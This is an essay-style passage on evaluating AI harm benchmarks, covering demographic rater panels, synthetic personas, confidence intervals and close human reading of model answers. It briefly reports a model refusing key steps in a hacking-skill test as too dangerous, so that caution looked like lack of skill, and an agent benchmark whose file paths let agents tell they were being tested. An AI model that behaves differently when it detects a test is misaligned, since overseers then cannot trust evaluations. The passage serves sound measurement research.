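Simulated people can also be caricatures. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models sometimes switched languages when they played Hispanic people, which fits the stereotype of the perpetual foreigner. Two of five models in the study gave opinions that were further from the real groups' opinions than random answers would have been.

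These errors are hard to notice when models supply both the questions and the ratings. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) used a Llama model to write safety questions meant to reflect worldviews such as that of a female college student from an urban Asian background, and separate language models as the raters. This design can show how models represent different groups, but checking whether those representations are accurate requires real members of the groups.

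Simulated raters add little independent evidence. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concluded that a larger panel of models can't replace independent evaluation. A thousand personas played by one model would probably share even more of their errors.

Xu and colleagues recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly, labelling them clearly and never substituting them for the judgements of real, diverse people. It is safer to use synthetic ratings to decide where to collect human ones. Wan and colleagues varied the gender and ethnicity of imaginary raters to see how much the predicted disagreement changed. A large change suggests that a text's label depends on who rates it, so that text is a good candidate for a larger human panel.

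### Whose judgement should count?

Equal votes are appealing because everyone may have to live with the same models, and nobody has to prove that their opinion deserves more weight than a neighbour's. But the people who outvote an objection may bear none of the harm. A representative panel could approve all of model A's jokes because 95% of its members are not the people being mocked. Gordon and colleagues note that democracies also limit what a bare majority can do, for instance by dividing power between two chambers.

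The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose work Branford and Kraft apply to benchmarks, used "domination" for arrangements that exclude groups from decision-making. An outvoted minority still took part in the decision, so it was not excluded. But if a benchmark publishes only the majority label, its users can't tell that a minority objected.

The case for giving extra weight to the people targeted is that they may recognise an insult that outsiders miss, and that they live with its effects. Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists. But it is often less clear who is affected. An answer that criticises a religion affects devout believers, people who have left the faith and women who want to reform it, and these groups may want opposite verdicts.

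On questions of fact, such as whether a dose of a drug is dangerous, expertise should count for more than how many people hold a view or who they are. But a pharmacologist has no special authority on whether a joke is demeaning. Legal standards have the advantage that courts and legislatures can revise them in public, but even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and local law can conflict with a minority's rights.

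In deliberation, raters explain their verdicts to one another and then vote again. This can correct mistakes, supply missing context and produce reasons that a benchmark's makers can publish. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which moderation seemed more legitimate when juries of users made the decisions. Discussion is slow, though, and confident speakers can pressure others into agreeing. Comparing private votes before and after the discussion would show how many raters changed their minds, and their written reasons would help show why.

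None of these standards suits every kind of harm, so it makes sense to choose one according to the kind of harm being scored. Experts should decide whether instructions would work or advice is dangerous. When a remark demeans a group, its members' judgments deserve extra weight. Counting everyone's vote equally is reasonable for matters such as swearing, where no group has a special stake. A benchmark that covers all of these harms should report a separate score for each, because a single average would hide the different standards.

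### Stereotypes, vetoes and bigotry

One objection to group scores is that they stereotype people. Most of the variation between raters is within groups, which supports the objection. But saying that 70% of the Black raters on a panel objected to a reply describes only that panel, including the 30% who did not object. It becomes a stereotype when somebody uses the figure to predict what a particular Black person thinks, as happens with a simulated rater. Jury learning partly avoids this by modelling individuals, and its displays show where each juror falls within their group.

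A second objection is that a small group could veto whatever it disliked, which is a real danger if an answer counts as unsafe whenever any group's majority objects. Suppose a benchmark has 30 groups, as DIVE does, and each group's panel wrongly flags a harmless answer 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one group will flag the answer 79% of the time. A model trained to avoid every such flag would refuse far too much.

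Benchmark makers can reduce the danger by counting only ratings from the group an answer is about, requiring a minimum number of raters, and checking the result with a second panel. They can also treat the group's verdict as grounds for review. Reviewers would then have to find out what the group objects to, since a religious group may object to a slur against its members or to an accurate account of a scandal, and only the slur should count against the model. Because reviewers could overrule the group, they should publish their reasons.

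Some people argue that certain views deserve no weight. Wan and colleagues cite research in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic. Counting those raters' labels equally would build their prejudice into the benchmark. But if the benchmark's makers can remove raters for their views, they could exclude anyone whose verdicts they disliked and still present the result as public opinion.

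A survey of opinion should include bigoted raters, because they are part of the public it describes. But a benchmark's makers don't have to use the survey's result as the standard for a safe answer. If they think dialect should never count as harmful, they can write that into a policy and train raters to apply it. Critics can then argue with the rule, which is harder when the makers have quietly removed some of the raters.

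### Reporting the split and its uncertainty

Readers can judge an aggregation rule only if they can see the verdicts it combines, so a benchmark's makers should publish every rater's verdict with an anonymous identifier. They should also say whether raters gave opinions or applied a policy, give the score under at least two rules, and report the number of disputed answers separately. "A: 0% unsafe by majority, with 10 of 10 answers disputed" is far more informative than "A: 0% unsafe". The makers can withhold some demographic details where a group is so small that its members might be identifiable.

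A confidence interval should reflect the choice of raters as well as the choice of items. If each of K raters judges all N items, the variance of an average score is approximately

variance = (item variance / N) + (rater variance / K) + (remaining variance / (N × K))

The second term represents differences in strictness between raters, and adding items doesn't reduce it. People often average the verdicts on each item and calculate an interval from the spread of those averages, which leaves this term out. Suppose an average of 34% of verdicts are "unsafe", and the standard deviations are 25 percentage points between items, 20 between raters and 35 for everything else. An interval calculated this way would omit the 20-point variation between raters.

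| Design | 95% interval from the shortcut | 95% interval including raters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, 5 raters | ±2.9 points | ±17.8 points |
| 4,000 items, 5 raters | ±0.9 points | ±17.6 points |
| 400 items, 50 raters | ±2.5 points | ±6.1 points |

The figures for five raters are still too optimistic, because five people give a poor estimate of how much raters differ. Scores for small groups have the same problem. With these values, the score of a ten-person group has an interval of about ±13 points.

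Using the same raters for two models makes the comparison more precise, because a strict rater is usually strict with both. This doesn't help when a group objects to only one of the models. If five people from the panel in the worked example judged all the answers, there would be about a 1 in 13 chance that none of them was Muslim, in which case A's average score would be 0%.

Researchers can also estimate a score's uncertainty by resampling. They draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and draw raters in the same way, keeping each rater's verdicts together. They then recalculate the score, repeat this a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results. For each group's score, they draw separately within that group.

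In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how tracking which rater gave each rating affects statistical significance. They used the 350 chatbot conversations to simulate a model that matched the human ratings and a worse one with 30% of its responses changed at random. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value for the difference between the models was 0.019 when they ignored rater identity and 0.045 when they included it. On a toxicity dataset, including rater identity raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

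Many datasets don't identify their raters, which rules out this calculation. Most also have too few raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common measures. Using more raters per item doesn't have to require a larger budget. In *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset, almost always with more than ten raters per item. A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings might therefore do better with 50 items and 20 raters each than with 200 items and five raters each, although 50 items can't cover many kinds of harm.

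## What does close reading by people add to automated scores?

When two scorers label the same answers differently, counting shows how often they disagree, but someone has to read the answers to find out why. Social scientists call this reading qualitative analysis when it is done systematically. Readers choose cases for a stated reason, such as an unusually high score, rather than picking a few shocking answers to quote. They attach short labels, called codes, to what they find and write down the words that justify each one. Then they compare their codes with another reader's and revise any that don't fit the material.

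Candello and colleagues asked participants to choose between AI answers and less harmful rewritten versions. To learn why people chose as they did, the team closely read 1,083 written comments and interviews with 17 of the participants. Two researchers coded the material independently and agreed on a codebook, a list of codes with definitions. They reviewed their approach after about every four interviews, turned to a third researcher when they couldn't agree, and stopped when they found no new explanations.

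Participants' choices would have been hard to interpret without their comments and interviews. On three questions about whether the rewriting had removed the harm, participants chose the rewritten answer 66% of the time on average, but the rate was 90% for the question on self-defence, 98% for moral values and 9% for patriotism. The comments and interviews suggest that people sometimes preferred the original because the rewritten answer, though harmless, avoided the question, as when the prompt asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious. Many participants advised changing only the harmful words, which a developer can do.

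Codes change partly because people work out what they are looking for by reading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people needed criteria to grade model outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones as they went, which is called criteria drift. Readers who revise a code therefore have to recheck the answers they coded earlier.

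### Four patterns in disputed prompts

Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which their five benchmarks' scorers disagreed most, and found four recurring patterns.

Some prompts asked how a harm works, such as how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others labelled an answer unsafe only if it gave step-by-step detail. The average unsafe rates already showed that some scorers were stricter than others. Close reading showed that they differed partly in how much detail they allowed, which a benchmark's makers can specify in the instructions.

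Other prompts were hypothetical, such as those asking how a person might react if somebody collected their travel history or mental-health information without consent. Scorers differed on whether reflecting on such a scenario counts as unsafe. The person asking could well be the victim, so a model's unsafe rate may rise because it helped someone with a privacy complaint.

Prompts in the first person caused a different problem, because some scorers gave more weight to the user's stated intention and others to how specific the answer was. One prompt asked for ways "I could" use phone calls to obtain personal details. If a model replied only that companies ask callers security questions, the user's intention would be bad but the answer would be nearly useless. Readers can't tell from an average score whether it reflects the intention or the answer.

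On subjects such as race and politics, models often refused but then explained the issue. Scorers that checked for any ethical concern could flag these answers, while others rated them safe. If a developer trained a model to explain its refusals, the model's unsafe rate might rise even though it gave no more harmful help.

Most of the examples concern privacy, the category in which the benchmarks agreed least about which models were safer. The patterns may plausibly explain that disagreement, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell don't report how many prompts they read, whether two people sorted them independently, or how common each pattern was. They also had no human labels to show which scorers were right. Researchers could test one explanation by rewriting the first-person prompts in the third person and checking whether the scorers agree more often.

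Reading can also show that a test measured something other than what its name suggests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK and US government AI institutes and other organisations, describes a test of hacking skill with unexpectedly low scores. The researchers read some of the records and found several cases in which the model had declined to take key steps, often describing them as too dangerous, so those failures reflected caution rather than a lack of skill. A keyword search missed some of the refusals.

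Dubois and colleagues also mention a flaw in AgentHarm, the test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Researchers discovered only after its release that some error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark". An agent that read the path could tell it was being tested, and its score would not have shown this.

### The case for interpretation

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) make a more general case against scoring every answer as right or wrong in *Computational Hermeneutics*. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation, which scholars developed for texts, works of art and historical events. They start from the claim that meaning depends on context. Someone who reads *Huckleberry Finn* today relates to it differently from an American reader in the 19th century. Several readings can also be legitimate at once, because communities make sense of the world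 in different ways. And readings conflict, because what people find in a text depends on what they bring to it, and nobody can try every combination of reader and text.

Kommers and colleagues write mainly about cultural activities, such as composing a song or talking with a friend. Their argument is strongest for jokes and stereotypes, and much weaker for harms that barely depend on context, such as nerve-agent instructions. Readers still have to justify an interpretation from the words and the context, so some interpretations are better than others. Whoever decides whether to release a model eventually needs a verdict, but can consider the competing interpretations first.

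The paper proposes three principles for benchmarks: they should be iterative, include people, and measure cultural context as well as model output. Iteration is the easiest to apply, because a second model can play the user over several turns, as in the SimpleAudit tool for Norwegian agencies. Kommers and colleagues cite a study in which some behaviour, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after several turns.

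Including people is feasible but expensive. Benchmark developers without the budget for a trial like Google DeepMind's can still have people read a sample of the answers. Measuring context is the hardest, because no list can contain everything relevant about a culture. Kommers and colleagues point to a benchmark that compares the social norms of Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos. This approach is feasible, but it treats each country as one culture.

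*Computational Hermeneutics* contains no experiment, but *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from AI-generated images. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of a wink explains what the wink meant, while a thin one records only that one eye closed. In the study, thirty-seven people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka suggested prompts about their own cultures, commented individually on the resulting images, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours.

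Some of the participants' judgements needed little interpretation, such as whether an image of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower looked like the real tower. Others required local knowledge. One Pakistani participant objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at the press club, because women go there to protest. Another saw a Western stereotype in a set of images in which every man had a beard. The depiction of each man could be accurate on its own, so a check for factual errors would find none.

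The workshops also showed that it is hard to find readers who know a setting. Two Pakistani participants described quite different ways of celebrating the holiday Nauroz, and a third had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. Some participants could say only that an image had the wrong "vibe", which is too vague to use as a grading instruction.

### What raters write when they can explain themselves

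Most raters of harm only tick boxes, but *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, presented at the AI ethics conference AIES in 2025) examines what raters write when they can add comments. The raters and AI-generated images appear to be the same as those in the DIVE dataset. Each rater scored about 50 images and could select reasons such as violence or bias. They left 5,372 comments, on 16.8% of the ratings. The researchers grouped the comments into themes, starting with the images that had the most comments and working down.

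Many comments described emotions that were not among the listed reasons. Fear was the most common, with 233 mentions, many of them about images that the raters had not labelled harmful. Although the instructions told raters to give priority to the image, some judged the prompt separately, as in "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Poor image quality also affected judgements of harm. One rater took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a different distorted face as a harmless glitch.

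To study moral reasoning, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for six moral concerns, including care, equality and purity (which is linked to disgust). It found at least one in 24.4% of the comments but only 7.0% of the prompts. Comments that expressed care, equality or purity tended to accompany higher harm ratings. These figures are less reliable than the themes the researchers found by reading. When they tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that people had labelled, only 31% of the posts it marked for purity concerned purity, and it found only 20% of those that did. The correlation also doesn't show that moral concern caused the higher ratings, because raters who consider an image harmful are more likely to give a moral reason.

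A third of the raters wrote no comments, while 14% wrote more than 20 each and produced at least 35% of the total. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of reasons people have, but not of how common each reason is. Black raters were stricter on average, but for one image whose prompt involved a racial slur, every Black rater chose "safe" and every other rater chose "unsafe". The researchers could not ask follow-up questions, which might have explained the reversal.

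### Can a language model do the reading?

Most close reading could be automated if language models could judge interpretations as well as people do. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using interviews with eight maths teachers. Five models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 excerpts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them all. People scored 60 of the interpretations on accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three readers for each interpretation.

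The automated judge and the people ranked the same two of the five models lowest but ordered the other three differently. Two random rankings would share the same bottom two one time in ten, so this agreement is weak evidence. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which takes no interpretive skill to notice. Han and colleagues conclude that automated judges are better suited to eliminating poor models than to choosing between good ones.

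The judge's scores for individual interpretations were less useful. A model interpreted the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" as the speaker describing extensive experience as an educator. People rated this interpretation 2.22 out of 5, but the judge gave it 5. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model described the interviewer as astonished. People rated this 4.89, but the judge gave it 2 because the interviewer had not explicitly said so. A harm grader that relied on explicit statements in this way would miss a veiled threat.

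However, the judge is an old model, and some disagreement was inevitable because its criteria differed from the readers'. For example, it had to assess whether an interpretation stayed within the given text. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same instructions as three people with experience in qualitative research. On qualities such as leading questions and rapport, the model's agreement with their median rating was moderate, about the same as their agreement with one another.

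Automation does better once people have settled the categories. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models matched the experts' choice of a person's main need in 90.2% to 92.6% of transcripts. When they erred, they mostly chose a need that was real but secondary. A program can also search every answer for a known pattern without fatigue, at a scale no team of readers could match. Individual raters are not very consistent. In the study by Han and colleagues, a single person's ratings had a reliability of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, and averaging three people's ratings raised it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

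### Combining scores with reading

These strengths suggest a procedure in which people find and define the problems and programs count them.

1. Run the benchmark with several scorers, and save every answer and verdict.
2. Draw a sample of the answers on which the scorers disagree, and random samples of the answers that all of them label harmful or all label safe.
3. Have at least two people who know the language and setting label the sampled answers and write down their reasons, without seeing the verdicts or the models' names.
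4. Where their reasons reveal a gap, change the definition of harm or the grading instructions.
5. Grade all the answers again, check the new verdicts against human labels on answers that nobody used for the revision, and publish the old and new unsafe rates.

Hiding the automated verdicts matters because human reviewers may defer to them. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), five people reviewed 742 test records while seeing an automated scanner's findings, which may have made them more likely to agree with the scanner. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling scores near the threshold, extreme scores and cases where repeated runs gave different results. They also recommend taking extra cases from rare but important groups, such as conversations about mental-health crises.

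Reading the answers that automated scorers disagree on is the most efficient way to find errors, but it misses errors that all the scorers share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models classified 1,000 sentence pairs, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong about 29 of them (9.1%). On the other 681, the majority was wrong about 251. Someone who read only the disputed pairs would have found 90% of the errors and had no reason to suspect the rest. Adding another type of judge may not help, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that LLM judges made nearly all the same confident errors as a different kind of grader.

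Shared errors can matter more in harm benchmarks because most answers are safe, and even a small error rate in a large group produces many errors. The table shows a hypothetical run with 1,000 answers.

| Scorers' verdicts | Answers | Answers read | Harmful, according to readers | Estimated harmful in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| All "harmful" | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
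| All "safe" | 860 | 100 | 3 | 26 |

The estimated unsafe rate is 12.2%. Readers who skipped the last group of 860 answers would have reported 9.6%. But the estimate for that group is very rough because it rests on three harmful answers in a sample of 100. Its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 73 harmful answers, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 10% to 17%. Even if the readers had found no harmful answers in the sample, the group could still contain about 26.

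A model that revises grading instructions may preserve the original mistake. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model drafted instructions for grading written reports, and a judge that used them passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model then wrote 72 test reports, and the judge gave the expected verdict on at least 71 of them in every round of revision. After three rounds the instructions were no better, because the model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed to over 80%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) likewise found that clarifying instructions without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people.

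Local readers can help write the scoring instructions as well as label outputs. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes an exploratory project in which community members helped design criteria for images of their culture, which a model then applied. Written criteria won't capture the "vibe" that participants in South Asia couldn't explain, so people would still have to judge some answers directly.

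### Objections to close reading

Close reading is slow, but a modest amount is feasible. Two people each reading all 240 answers in the example, at three minutes per answer, would need 24 hours in total. The time needed rises quickly with every added language and community, and workshops like those in South Asia take far longer. A team with a small budget could reserve workshops for harms that depend heavily on the setting and leave factual checks to programs.

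Closely reading a small sample can prove that a problem exists, since one clear case is enough, but showing how common the problem is takes a random sample or an automated count. Dubois and colleagues similarly warn that exploring records is not rigorous evidence by itself.

Readers also bring their own standpoint. One of the Pakistani participants admitted to having a biased view of Africa and said it would affect any evaluation of African images. Automated scoring has the same problem, because the person who wrote its instructions also had a standpoint. If readers write down their reasons, a critic can at least see what they relied on, and readers from different backgrounds may notice one another's assumptions.

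A more serious objection is that different readers may not reach the same results, and qualitative researchers disagree about how to answer it. Some teams have several people code the same material independently and measure their agreement. Others follow reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's perspective as part of the analysis and doesn't expect two people to produce identical codes. For a harm benchmark, it helps to separate finding a problem from confirming it. If only one reader in five notices that a judge overlooks refusals at the end of Farsi answers, the finding is still useful as long as others can check it. Labels used to calculate an unsafe rate need a stricter standard, with several readers per answer and published agreement figures.

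Reading harmful material can also hurt the readers. Raters in the study by Wang and colleagues described images as distressing, and one wrote that an image "gave me the chills". An internal ethics committee reviewed the study before data collection. The researchers told participants about the risks and let them stop at any time, but did not measure whether the work had lasting effects. Teams can reduce exposure by letting readers decline certain subjects, limiting the hours they spend on disturbing material and removing near-duplicates with software. The readers who know a setting best may also be the people the material targets, so a team that relies on their judgement should pay them properly and offer them support.
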